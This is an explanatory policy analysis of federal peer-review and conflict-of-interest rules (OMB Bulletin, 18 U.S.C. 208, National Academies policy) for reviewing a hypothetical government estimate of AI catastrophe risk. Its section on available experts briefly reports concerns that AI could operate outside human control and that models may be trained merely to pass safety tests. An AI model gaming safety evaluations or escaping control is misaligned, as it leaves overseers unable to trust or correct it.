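# Who Can Independently Review a Federal Estimate of AI Catastrophe Risk? Conflicts of Interest and Peer Review

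## What a federal AI catastrophe estimate is and why it would be peer reviewed

An AI catastrophe estimate is a published figure or range for the probability, and sometimes the cost, of a national or global disaster caused by artificial intelligence. If a United States agency planned to publish one as its official view, federal rules would generally require independent specialists to review the draft first. The agency would also have to check those specialists for conflicts of interest. Suitable reviewers may be hard to find because many of the people who know the subject best have a financial stake in it or have already taken a public position.

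The most natural reviewers work for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They have seen the strongest systems up close. But a high estimate could justify a rule that costs their employers a lot of money, so critics of the industry would expect them to push the number down. Other critics suspect they would push it up. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear so that a few companies would control AI. The journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026) recounts this in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* and points out that LeCun's side had an interest too, since a licensing law would fall hardest on developers that give their models away.

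Some candidates have also publicly estimated the risk themselves. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). If an agency appointed this researcher, critics would quickly object that its reviewer already had a settled opinion.

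Turning to people outside the companies raises different objections. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom serve or have served in the US government. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey, and a frontier developer unhappy with the result would surely mention it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the respondents themselves worried that the government's dependence on industry expertise leaves it open to regulatory capture, in which companies come to steer the officials who are supposed to regulate them.

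### What the estimate would be for

The most likely use for such an estimate is to justify or reject a rule on frontier developers. No such binding federal rule exists yet. Members of Congress from both parties have introduced bills that would require "kill switches" in powerful models, reports of serious safety incidents, or government testing before release, but none appeared to be advancing in September 2026, according to Israel Hayom (2026). The White House has instead asked leading developers to voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release.

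If an agency wrote a binding rule with large economic effects, it would normally compare the rule's costs and benefits in a regulatory impact analysis. For a rule meant to prevent a disaster, the expected benefit is the reduction in the disaster's probability multiplied by the loss the disaster would cause.

In this invented example, whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test depends on the probability the agency assigns to an AI catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would kill one million people and the agency values each life at $13 million, for a total loss of $13 trillion. A proposed rule would cost $5 billion and cut the probability of the catastrophe by a tenth. If the agency puts the probability at 1%, the rule lowers it to 0.9%. The benefit is a thousandth of $13 trillion, or $13 billion, so the rule passes. If the agency puts the probability at 0.1%, the rule lowers it to 0.09%. The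 benefit is then $1.3 billion, and the rule fails.

The $13 million is a "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Agencies now use slightly higher figures. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) uses $14.2 million. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) report *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The example gives the following results across that range.

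| Value per life | Benefit at 1% | Benefit at 0.1% | Probability at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.6 million (HHS low) | $6.6 billion | $0.66 billion | 0.76% |
| $13 million (the example) | $13 billion | $1.3 billion | 0.38% |
| $14.1 million (HHS central) | $14.1 billion | $1.41 billion | 0.35% |
| $21.5 million (HHS high) | $21.5 billion | $2.15 billion | 0.23% |

The rule passes at 1% and fails at 0.1% in every row, so an argument over the value of life would not change either result. The example simplifies a good deal by counting only deaths and assuming that society values a million deaths in one disaster the same as a million separate deaths. It also assumes that the rule cuts the risk by a tenth, which matters as much as the probability because the agency multiplies the two. At a 1% probability, a rule that cut the risk by a thirtieth would have a benefit of about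 $4.3 billion and fail.

Real forecasts fall on both sides of the break-even line. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people alive within a five-year period (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert said 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The example concerns a million deaths, a far smaller catastrophe, so its probability should be at least as high. A single judgment about how fast AI will improve can change an estimate tenfold, which is enough to change the result in the example.

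The figure also depends on how the disaster is defined and who is asked. The same panel gave a median of 62% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. In an earlier study with 22 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a "concerned" group of specialists in the field gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. A "skeptical" group, mostly generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 0.12%. An agency that drew all its reviewers from one of these groups could expect a very different report than if it drew them all from the other.

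### No federal figure so far

As of December 2026, no federal body appeared to have published a numerical probability of an AI catastrophe. The clearest evidence is from September, when Klippenstein examined the main official threat documents. The intelligence agencies wrote in their 2026 Annual Threat Assessment that humans must keep control of the machines, but did not mention extinction. The Department of Homeland Security listed dangers such as disinformation, cybercrime and the spread of chemical and biological knowledge.

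Congress already requires something close to a federal estimate of AI catastrophe risk. Federal law directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress every ten years on global catastrophic and existential risk, including expert estimates of its likelihood over the next 30 years. The law lists emerging technologies among the possible sources. But the Secretary must give a separate estimate for each threat only "where reasonably feasible and credible", so the report may give no number for AI. RAND, a research organization, prepared the 2024 assessment for the department and treated AI mainly as something that adds disorder to other dangers.

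An agency could also choose not to quantify the risk. The Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting numbers and dollar values on the benefits of its air pollution rules. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Resources for the Future, 2026) calls that decision unsupported. President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (White House, 2025) might also discourage an AI estimate. Under the order, agencies are to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires them or where they are otherwise pertinent. A catastrophe that would kill a million people and has a 0.1% chance of happening is unlikely, but people disagree about whether planning for it is overly precautionary. The head of an agency can also decide that the order does not apply to national security or homeland security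 work.

### Which assessments need review

The duty to seek peer review comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets information-quality rules for agencies. Its *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), usually called the Bulletin, set the first government-wide standards. Before then, some agencies had peer review policies and others had none. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*, an early draft in 2003 alarmed some observers, who feared that politicians or regulated companies could manipulate a review system centered on OMB. OMB rewrote the draft and left agencies much more discretion.

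The Bulletin requires an agency to arrange peer review of "influential scientific information", meaning information that the agency can reasonably expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. The category includes scientific assessments, which OMB defines broadly enough to cover the use of professional judgment "to bridge uncertainties in the available information". An AI catastrophe estimate would consist largely of such judgment. The requirement applies only to official views, so an official who mentioned a personal figure of 10% in a speech would not trigger it. But an agency that published the Forecasting Research Institute's median as the basis for a rule would need a review, even though outsiders had produced the number.

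A stricter tier of review applies to "highly influential" assessments, meaning those that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any one year, are novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or are of significant interest to several agencies. The first official probability of an AI catastrophe would qualify as novel and controversial whatever its economic effect. For these assessments, the agency must give reviewers enough information about the underlying data and models to understand how it reached its conclusions. Where feasible, it must also release the draft for public comment and hold a meeting where the public can address the reviewers.

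An agency could avoid peer review in several ways. It need not seek review of certain national security information if review would interfere with secrecy or speed, so an estimate that rested on classified tests of AI models might be exempt. Time-sensitive health and safety information is also exempt, and the head of an agency can waive or defer review for a compelling reason. Regulatory impact analyses are exempt because other parts of the government already review them, but the data and models they rely on are not. In the invented example, the comparison of $13 billion with $5 billion would need no peer review, but a model that produced the 1% would. An agency that wrote "1%" into its analysis with no model behind it might argue that there was nothing to review. Nobody could sue to enforce the Bulletin, because OMB wrote it as a matter of internal management.

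### What reviewers do

Reviewers work from a written "charge", the agency's instructions on what to examine. OMB advises agencies to settle the charge before picking reviewers, and to combine specific technical questions with a request for a broad evaluation. Reviewers should separate established facts from professional judgments and make sure the draft describes its uncertainties clearly. The agency must not ask them for advice on policy, which OMB says includes how much uncertainty is acceptable and how much precaution to build into an analysis.

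In the example, the agency could ask reviewers whether the evidence supports a figure closer to 1% or to 0.1%, and whether a one-tenth cut is a reasonable guess at the rule's effect, but not whether the country should spend $5 billion to guard against such an unlikely disaster. In practice, the two kinds of question overlap. If the evidence fits anything from 0.1% to 1%, choosing the top of the range is partly a decision about precaution, which belongs to officials. The choice of reviewers matters so much in large part because a reviewer with strong views on AI regulation could push the agency toward one end of the range while talking only about evidence.

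Agency officials make the final decision even after peer review, but for a highly influential assessment they must answer the reviewers in writing. The agency must state where it agrees or disagrees, what it has done or will do about the criticisms, and why it thinks those steps are enough. It must post this response online with the charge and the reviewers' report. If the reviewers called a 1% estimate unfounded and the agency kept it, the agency would have to publish its reasons.

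Peer reviewers are chosen for their expertise by the agency or an organization acting for it, whereas anyone may comment on a proposed rule, including the companies it would bind. The agency does not choose the commenters or check them for conflicts. OpenAI could file a comment arguing for 0.1%, and a campaign group could file one arguing for 10%. OMB does not accept public comment as a substitute for peer review, partly because the experts who know a field best may never file a comment, and partly because an open process cannot guarantee that qualified and impartial specialists have examined the draft. OMB also wants a rule's key science reviewed before the agency announces its regulatory options, while the agency can still easily change its mind.

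### How agencies choose reviewers

The Bulletin sets out four considerations for choosing reviewers. Expertise, which OMB calls the most important factor, means the knowledge, experience and skills that the review requires. Balance means that the group reflects the range of respected scientific views on the subject, not the range of political or commercial interests. Independence means that a reviewer had no part in producing the draft and, in the stricter tier, normally does not work for the sponsoring agency. A conflict of interest is a financial or other interest that could impair a reviewer's objectivity or give a person or organization an unfair competitive advantage.

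Reviewers must first have the expertise to judge the estimate, so an agency cannot simply choose people with no connection to AI. Which expertise they need is debatable, since the draft might combine evidence about how AI models behave with forecasting methods, statistics and the economics of regulation. OMB expects reviewers to cover all the disciplines that a document spans, and it treats statistical expertise as essential for reviewing models. It also accepts that an agency sometimes cannot get the expertise it needs without using a reviewer who has a conflict of interest.

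## The federal rules on reviewers' conflicts of interest

The conflict-of-interest rule that applies to a reviewer depends on the reviewer's legal status. A criminal statute covers experts who review the estimate as government employees, even temporary ones. For outsiders, the Bulletin requires the agency to "adopt or adapt" the policy of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government under a charter from Congress. An AI researcher might therefore need a written waiver to join an agency's advisory committee because of shares they own, but face only an administrative policy when reviewing the draft by letter.

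### Government employees and temporary appointees

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, is a criminal statute that bars executive branch employees from working on certain matters in which they have a financial interest. It also covers special government employees, the outside experts whom agencies appoint for temporary duties. These experts may work at most 130 days in any 365 (Senator Warren's office, 2025), and they can keep a private salary. A professor who joined an agency committee for four meetings would usually have this status. A willful violation of section 208 can bring up to five years in prison.

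The statute applies only to people who take part in a matter "personally and substantially", and it expressly includes recommendations and "the rendering of advice" as ways of taking part. A reviewer who told the agency that its 1% estimate was too high would be taking part, even though officials make the final decision, but a clerk who formatted the reviewer's report would not.

The statute also applies only if the employee knows of a financial interest in the matter, but that interest can belong to someone else. It counts the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, an employer, any organization the person serves as an officer, director or trustee, and any organization with which the person is negotiating a job. Lawyers call these "imputed" interests. A university statistician whose husband owned OpenAI shares would be treated as if she owned them herself. In an example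 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an advisory committee member sits on the board of regents of a state university system. Without a waiver, the member may not take part in matters affecting another university in the system, because a regent's duties extend to the whole system.

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which interprets the federal ethics rules, says in *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) that the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest. An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the money, and predictable if it is a real possibility rather than speculation. In the invented example, lowering the estimate from 1% to 0.1% would defeat a rule that costs $5 billion. If five frontier developers would have shared that cost equally, each would save $1 billion, and a reviewer who worked for one of them would have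 a clear conflict. A reviewer whose shares would rise only because the whole economy did better would not have a conflict under this standard.

### When an estimate is a "particular matter"

Section 208 covers only a "particular matter", and it is hard to say whether an AI catastrophe estimate is one. OGE's 2014 handout *The Nettlesome Question of Particular Matters of General Applicability* sorts government work by how narrowly it focuses on particular people. The broadest matters concern the public at large, and section 208 does not cover them. Others focus on a "discrete and identifiable" class, such as the companies in one industry. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2021) calls these particular matters of general applicability. Section 208 covers them, along with the narrowest group, matters involving specific parties,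 such as a contract or a lawsuit.

A particular matter can affect a large class. The *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists safety standards for trucks on interstate highways as an example, but treats a change in how taxpayers calculate depreciation as too broad. A rule on a handful of frontier developers is much narrower than a rule on trucks, so an estimate that an agency prepared to support it would almost certainly count as a particular matter.

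At the other extreme, an estimate in the ten-yearly report to Congress on global catastrophic risks would describe a danger to everyone, alongside dangers unrelated to AI, and would not propose to regulate any company. An ethics official could reasonably treat it as too broad for section 208 to apply, and an OpenAI employee on temporary federal appointment might then be free to review it.

The rules are difficult to apply when an estimate begins as general research and later becomes the basis for a rule. OMB wants the review done before an agency announces its regulatory options, so an ethics official would have to decide whether the estimate concerns a discrete class before anyone had defined that class. An agency that already had a rule on frontier developers in mind would be unwise to call the estimate general, because the companies or their critics would later object to the reviewers'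 shares. A cautious agency would choose reviewers as if the rule already existed.

### Exemptions

Congress let OGE exempt financial interests that are too remote or too small to matter, and OGE's *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (1996) set exemptions for the whole executive branch. Diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever their value, so retirement savings in a broad stock fund do not disqualify a reviewer. Funds that concentrate on one industry, such as semiconductors, are exempt only up to a dollar limit.

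Small holdings of individual stocks are also exempt. In the 2021 edition of the regulations, an employee could work on a rule affecting a whole class of companies while owning up to $25,000 of stock in any one of them and $50,000 in all of them together. The exemption applies only to publicly traded stock, so a reviewer with $5,000 of shares in a developer not yet listed on a stock exchange would need a waiver, while one with $20,000 of Google stock would not.

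Another exemption seems to fit industry experts closely. A special government employee on an advisory committee may work on a matter of general applicability that affects his or her regular employer, as long as it affects the employer only as one member of a class. In OGE's example, a chemist who works for a drug company developing an AIDS vaccine may help an advisory committee recommend standards for AIDS vaccine trials, since the standards would affect every company in the field. By analogy, an Anthropic engineer might be able to review an estimate that supports a rule on all frontier developers.

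The exemption has two limits that would matter for AI. It does not cover stock in the employer, so an engineer whose pay included a large block of shares would still need a waiver. It also requires that the matter have no "special or distinct" effect on the employer. This requirement is easy to meet when the affected class has dozens of members. But if a rule applied only to models above a certain level of capability, and one company had the only such model, its employees could not use the exemption.

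### Waivers and the Sacks example

Someone with a disqualifying interest and no exemption must sell the interest, obtain a waiver or stay out of the matter (recusal). In a May 2025 ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025), the nominee for US Chief Technology Officer promised to follow section 208. A senior official can recuse from one matter and still do the rest of the job, but recusal rules out a peer reviewer whose only task is to assess one estimate.

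Section 208 allows two kinds of individual waiver. Under paragraph (b)(1), the official who appointed an employee can find that the employee's interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's services. Under paragraph (b)(3), which applies only to special government employees on advisory committees, the official certifies that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers*, the official must first review the person's financial disclosure report, and the waiver should describe the interest, the matters it covers and any limits on the person's role.

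The two tests could give opposite results for the same person. Suppose shares in a frontier developer make up 80% of an engineer's wealth. No official could plausibly call that interest insubstantial, so a (b)(1) waiver would be hard to defend. A (b)(3) waiver would still be possible if the agency could show that it needed the engineer's knowledge.

The best-known recent waivers went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a profile by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, dates his resignation to March 2026. Sacks was a policy adviser, not a peer reviewer, but the White House had to apply section 208 to his large portfolio of technology investments.

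Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver, which the White House counsel signed in March 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability" in that industry, according to The Lever. The White House reasoned that his remaining stake was a small share of his investments. Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, and the White House counted what remained in private companies as less than 3.8% of his investments. On a portfolio of $1 billion, 3.8% would be $38 million. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to OGE that the waiver mentions a consultation with the office, which the law requires, but stresses that the decision belongs to the White House (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She asked OGE whether and when the consultation had taken place.

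For AI, the argument was mostly about classification. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his stakes in the companies that build the leading models or run the largest data centers, including xAI and Meta. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) counted 449 remaining investments with ties to AI. The White House had classified 11 of them as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. It wrote that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", though many probably would in future. The filings did not give the value of the remaining stakes, so outsiders could not check whether they were insubstantial.

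In the NPR story *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (Michigan Public, 2025), Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis. Sacks answered that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments at great cost to himself and that OGE had approved the waivers.

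An agency would face the same classification problem with peer reviewers, since most technology companies now use AI in some way. A rule that bound only frontier developers would make the problem easier. A small software company that paid to use their models would be outside the class, and the effect on its share price would probably be too indirect to count. The White House had no such boundary to rely on with Sacks, because his job covered AI policy in general.

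The public can ask for a copy of a waiver but may not learn much from it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public availability of agency waivers* requires agencies to remove from a (b)(3) waiver any financial details beyond those the person had to disclose in a financial report. Agencies may also withhold anything exempt under the Freedom of Information Act.

### The appearance rule

A separate regulation, section 2635.502, covers apparent conflicts of interest that section 208 does not forbid. An employee should stay out of a matter if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the employee's impartiality, unless the agency authorizes the employee to take part. The rule covers, for example, an employee's relationship with an employer they left within the past year.

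The appearance rule mostly concerns matters that involve specific parties. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* gives the example of a Department of Labor employee who is helping to draft a safety law for all employers of five or more people. His wife works for a large corporation that would have to spend money to comply, but he may continue because the law does not involve specific parties. By the same reasoning, the rule would not automatically disqualify a special government employee who had left OpenAI six months earlier from reviewing an estimate for an industry-wide regulation. Employees who are worried about other circumstances should still consult ethics officials, and the agency could also choose someone else.

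### Outside reviewers

For reviewers who are not government employees, the starting point is the National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), written for the volunteer committees that produce the Academies' reports. The Bulletin takes its definition of a conflict of interest from this policy, which adds that the interest is ordinarily financial and that the committee's work must be able to affect it directly. Publicly stated opinions ordinarily count as a possible source of bias, not as a conflict.

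The Academies' policy is meant to be an objective test that involves no judgment of the person's character or ability to set the interest aside. It also rules out the argument that a holding is too small to influence someone as rich as its owner. The White House, by contrast, reasoned that a stake worth 3.8% of a very large fortune could count as insubstantial under section 208(b)(1).

The policy counts only current interests. A researcher who left Google two years ago and sold all her Google stock has no conflict. Neither does one who might apply for a job there someday, but one with a pending application does. Like section 208, the policy also counts the interests of a person's spouse, minor children, employer and business partners. It goes further by counting those of anyone else with whom the person shares substantial financial interests.

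How strictly the Academies apply this depends on the purpose of the study. For a broad scientific study, they may treat an industry job as a possible bias to balance against other members' views. Their example is an aerospace employee on a committee considering new space missions. For a study that an agency will use in regulation, they look for interests that the regulation would directly affect. A job at an affected company or significant stock in it would be a conflict, as would consulting for the company if the regulation could affect the consulting work or if the work concerned the same subject.

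Research money from an affected company is a conflict if the outcome of the regulation could affect the funding, or if the research directly concerns the subject of the regulation and the company limits the researcher's right to conduct it independently or publish the results. A professor with an unrestricted grant from a frontier developer might therefore have no conflict, as long as the agency's decision could not affect the grant.

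A reviewer can also have a conflict because the work could give someone an unfair competitive advantage, which is especially relevant to AI. If the estimate rested on confidential tests of OpenAI's systems, the agency would have to explain those tests to its reviewers, and a reviewer from Anthropic could learn commercially valuable information about a rival. The Academies' policy would keep proprietary information from such a reviewer unless there were safeguards to protect both companies. This conflict could exist even if the reviewer judged the probability of a catastrophe fairly.

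The policy also bars people from serving as reviewers when the main purpose of the review is to evaluate something they or their immediate employer produced. If an agency adopted the Forecasting Research Institute's figure as its own estimate, the Institute's staff could explain the study to the reviewers but could not serve as reviewers. An expert whose published papers were part of the literature behind the estimate would ordinarily be acceptable. The policy does not make clear whether someone who was one of many forecasters in the Institute's panel could serve, so an agency would have to decide whether one forecast among dozens makes the result that person's own work.

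The Academies will accept a conflict they consider unavoidable, but they must disclose it promptly and publicly. A conflict may be unavoidable if the person's qualifications are particularly valuable and the Academies cannot find anyone comparable without a conflict. Their lawyers and executive office decide this together. Candidates' detailed financial forms normally remain confidential, so the public learns that a conflict exists but not all of its details.

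### What the Bulletin adds

An agency that adapts the Academies' policy must still follow the Bulletin. The Office of Management and Budget wants agencies to consider reviewers' consulting arrangements, work as expert witnesses, honoraria (fees for speeches and similar services), and sources of grants and contracts, as well as their investments and jobs. When an estimate is relevant to a specific regulation, the agency must examine each reviewer's financial ties to the regulated companies, other stakeholders and the agency itself.

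Under the Bulletin, a research grant that a scientist won with his or her own proposal in a peer-reviewed competition generally raises no question of independence or conflict. OMB's reason is that an agency has little control over research it funds this way. A consulting contract with the agency is more troubling, as is a study that the agency and the scientist designed together. Although OMB's explanation concerns government grants, the binding sentence refers to research grants in general. A scientist with a competitive grant from a frontier developer could try to rely on it, but the Academies' test for funding from affected companies would fit better.

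The Bulletin is weakest on what to do after an agency finds a conflict. In the introduction, OMB says that under the stricter tier agencies are to "consider barring" scientists with conflicts, but the binding section omits those words and repeats the ordinary tier's instruction to adopt or adapt the Academies' policy. OMB also says in the introduction only that an agency using a conflicted reviewer "should consider" disclosing the conflict publicly, whereas an agency that adopted the Academies' policy as written would have to disclose it.

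The Bulletin's rules on the agency's own staff are much firmer. In the stricter tier, the agency must not use scientists it employs as reviewers, except special government employees hired only for the review. In rare cases, it can also use a leading government scientist who has essential expertise and no role in management or policy. That scientist must work for a different agency in the same Cabinet department, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must personally approve the choice in writing. The Bulletin has no comparable procedure for a scientist from a company that the rule would regulate. The agency must tell OMB in its annual report if it appointed anyone under an exception to the conflict or independence standards.

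Agencies also have some choice about which version of the Academies' policy to use. OMB's footnotes cite the 2003 text, which is attached to at least one federal disclosure form for outside reviewers. The Academies have since reorganized their rules, and their *Composition and Balance, Conflict of Interest, and Independence* page now lists separate policies for committees that develop findings, those that plan workshops and those that oversee the institution. The binding part of the Bulletin refers to the Academies' policy without a date, and "adopt or adapt" is loose enough to allow either version.

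### Panels, letters and contractors

An agency can partly decide which of these rules apply by choosing how to organize the review. If it sets up or controls a group that includes outsiders, and wants advice from the group as a whole, the group generally comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The agency must then write a charter for the committee, announce its meetings, generally hold them in public, and keep the membership "fairly balanced" in points of view. Members who give their own expert judgment normally become special government employees, so section 208 applies to them.

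Agencies can also appoint people to advisory committees as "representatives" who speak for an industry or another interest group. Section 208 does not apply to them, because the interest they speak for is known. A representative would be a poor choice for peer review, because the agency wants the reviewer's own view of the science.

The Act does not cover letter reviews, in which several experts each send the agency a separate report, because the agency is not seeking advice from a group. Letter reviews are also quicker, but OMB considers them more suitable for drafts that cover one discipline. It prefers panels when there is time, partly because panel members can learn from one another. It recommends the most rigorous kind of review, with confidential letters followed by public comment and a panel, for documents that are complex, multidisciplinary and novel. An AI catastrophe estimate is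 all of these, so an agency that used letters alone to avoid the Act would be choosing a review that OMB considers less suitable.

An agency can also pay a contractor to select the reviewers and run the panel. In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover a contractor's panel on the health effects of benzene, because the Environmental Protection Agency had neither established nor controlled it. The Bulletin still applies to such panels, and the contractor must check reviewers under the same policy the agency would use. Under a separate provision of the Act, an agency cannot use advice from a National Academies committee that it managed or controlled, and the Academies must do their best to avoid conflicts of interest, except unavoidable ones that are disclosed.

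| How the expert takes part | Main conflict rule | How someone with a conflict could still take part |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of another federal agency | Section 208 | Exemption or (b)(1) waiver |
| Special government employee on an advisory committee | Section 208 | Exemption, (b)(1) waiver or (b)(3) waiver |
| Outsider writing a letter review | Academies' policy, adopted or adapted by the agency | Agency accepts the conflict as unavoidable |
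| Outsider on a contractor's panel | The same policy, applied by the contractor | Contractor or agency accepts the conflict as unavoidable |

Under any of these arrangements, the agency must publish the reviewers' names and affiliations, but it does not have to attribute comments to individual reviewers. Readers might learn that a Google employee was one of six reviewers without learning whether that employee was the one who called the estimate too high.

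### The 2025 guidance on "Gold Standard Science"

President Trump's 2025 executive order on science lists nine principles, including unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. In June 2025 the White House sent agencies guidance on how to carry them out. Agencies must require researchers, reviewers and the officials involved in federal research to disclose all relevant conflicts. The guidance calls for standardized disclosure of "all financial, personal, or institutional interests", including in peer reviews. This is broader than the Academies' definition, in which the interest is ordinarily financial, and firmer than the Bulletin's suggestion that agencies consider disclosure.

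The guidance directs agencies to enforce strict policies and use independent oversight, but it does not set out when a conflict should disqualify a reviewer. It has no equivalent of the section 208 waiver or the Academies' test for an unavoidable conflict. An agency would still need the older rules to decide whether an expert with $100,000 of Nvidia stock could review its estimate.

Agencies are to give priority to "expertise, independence, and viewpoint diversity" when choosing reviewers. That phrase comes from a passage about research grants and contracts, so it may not apply to reviews of an agency's own assessments. An agency that did apply it would have to decide what counts as a viewpoint. Viewpoint diversity could mean the same thing as the Bulletin's balance of scientific perspectives, or an official could use it to justify adding reviewers who oppose or favor AI regulation.

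The guidance also encourages agencies to use AI to manage conflict-of-interest disclosures and detect bias in peer review. An agency that did so for an AI catastrophe estimate might use a frontier developer's model to help decide who is independent enough to review a document about frontier developers.

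## How the rules apply to the AI experts available

Companies build most of the leading AI models, so an expert with direct experience of those models has usually worked for a company. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024, up from about 60% in 2023. The 2024 edition found that about 71% of people who finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022 went into industry and 20% went into academia. In 2011 the shares were nearly equal, at around 41% each.

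Many academics have taken company money too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined the funding of AI professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The figure is several years old and includes past support, which the conflict rules mostly ignore, so an agency would have to ask each professor about current support.

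Far fewer people have studied catastrophic risk in depth. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on governance and other non-technical work. His count includes safety teams at frontier developers, and a job in AI safety may not involve estimating the probability of a disaster.

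AI experts outside the companies tend to work in small organizations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that specialist auditors check developers' safety claims against confidential information. None of its 48 authors lists an affiliation with a frontier developer. Thirteen list a university, and most of the rest work for nonprofits, think tanks or startups. Three work for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR's website lists about two dozen technical staff.

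An agency would also struggle to say who is qualified. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to take control, and that developers may simply have trained their models to do well on the existing safety tests. An agency reviewing a benzene assessment can look for toxicologists who have mastered an established method, but for an AI catastrophe estimate it would have to combine people who each know part of the subject.

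The small pool also makes it hard to rotate reviewers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies to do so because people may doubt the independence of a scientist who repeatedly reviews for the same agency, but it accepts repeat service when a reviewer's expertise is essential. It also tells agencies to consider asking the public and scientific societies for nominations, which might turn up people officials do not already know.

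### Employees of frontier developers

In the invented example, the agency needs reviewers for an estimate that supports a $5 billion rule on five frontier developers. The estimate would almost certainly be a particular matter, so section 208 would apply to an expert who joined an advisory committee as a special government employee. An expert who reviewed the draft by letter would come under the Academies' guidelines for studies used in regulation.

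A safety researcher who works for one of the five developers and holds shares in it has an obvious conflict of interest. If she joined the committee, the exemption for industry employees might cover her job, since the rule would affect her employer as one of a class, but it is unclear whether a class of five is big enough. If one company had to bear most of the cost, it would be hard to deny that the rule had a "special or distinct" effect on it. The exemption never covers shares in the employer, so she would need a waiver in any case.

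The official deciding on the waiver might start with the money at stake. Suppose a researcher owns $2 million in shares of her employer, which is worth $500 billion and would pay $1 billion of the rule's cost, or 0.2% of its value. If the share price fell by the same proportion, she would lose about $4,000. An official could call that insubstantial, but it covers only the direct cost of this rule. A high federal estimate of catastrophe risk could also lead to tougher rules later or frighten investors, and her loss might then be many times larger.

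An AI company employee serving as an outside reviewer would have a conflict because of her job alone, regardless of any shares she held. The agency could use her only if it declared the conflict unavoidable. It could most easily argue this when the estimate depends on knowledge that only insiders have, such as how a company's unreleased model behaves. But an employee of a rival company would not have that knowledge either, and an employee of the company itself might not be free to share it. The argument also gets weaker as more former employees and outside evaluators become available.

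The National Academies have a looser procedure for committees that review many grant or fellowship applications in fields with very few experts. People with conflicts can join these committees if they stay out of the decisions that affect them. The Academies must disclose the conflicts and keep a public record of each person's recusals. An AI catastrophe estimate is a single document, so a reviewer who stayed out of the part that affected her employer would have little left to review.

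### What a resignation changes

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to resign. As soon as a researcher took his advice and left, Section 208 would no longer treat the company's interests as hers. The Academies' policy would count the job as a past interest, so long as it "cannot reasonably affect current behavior". If she had no shares, she could review the estimate the following week, on a committee or by letter.

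However, Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that people who move from AI companies to assessment work may still hold equity, because they usually have to wait before they can cash it out. An engineer who had resigned from a developer in protest but still held $5,000 of unlisted shares would need a waiver to serve on an advisory committee, even though the exemption for industry employees might spare a current employee with no shares from needing one.

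A former employee who consults for the company, or who has applied to a rival developer, also has a current interest. It is less clear whether a promise not to criticize the former employer counts as one. The Academies' policy does not mention such agreements, but an agency could reasonably treat one as a current interest if breaking it could cost the former employee money.

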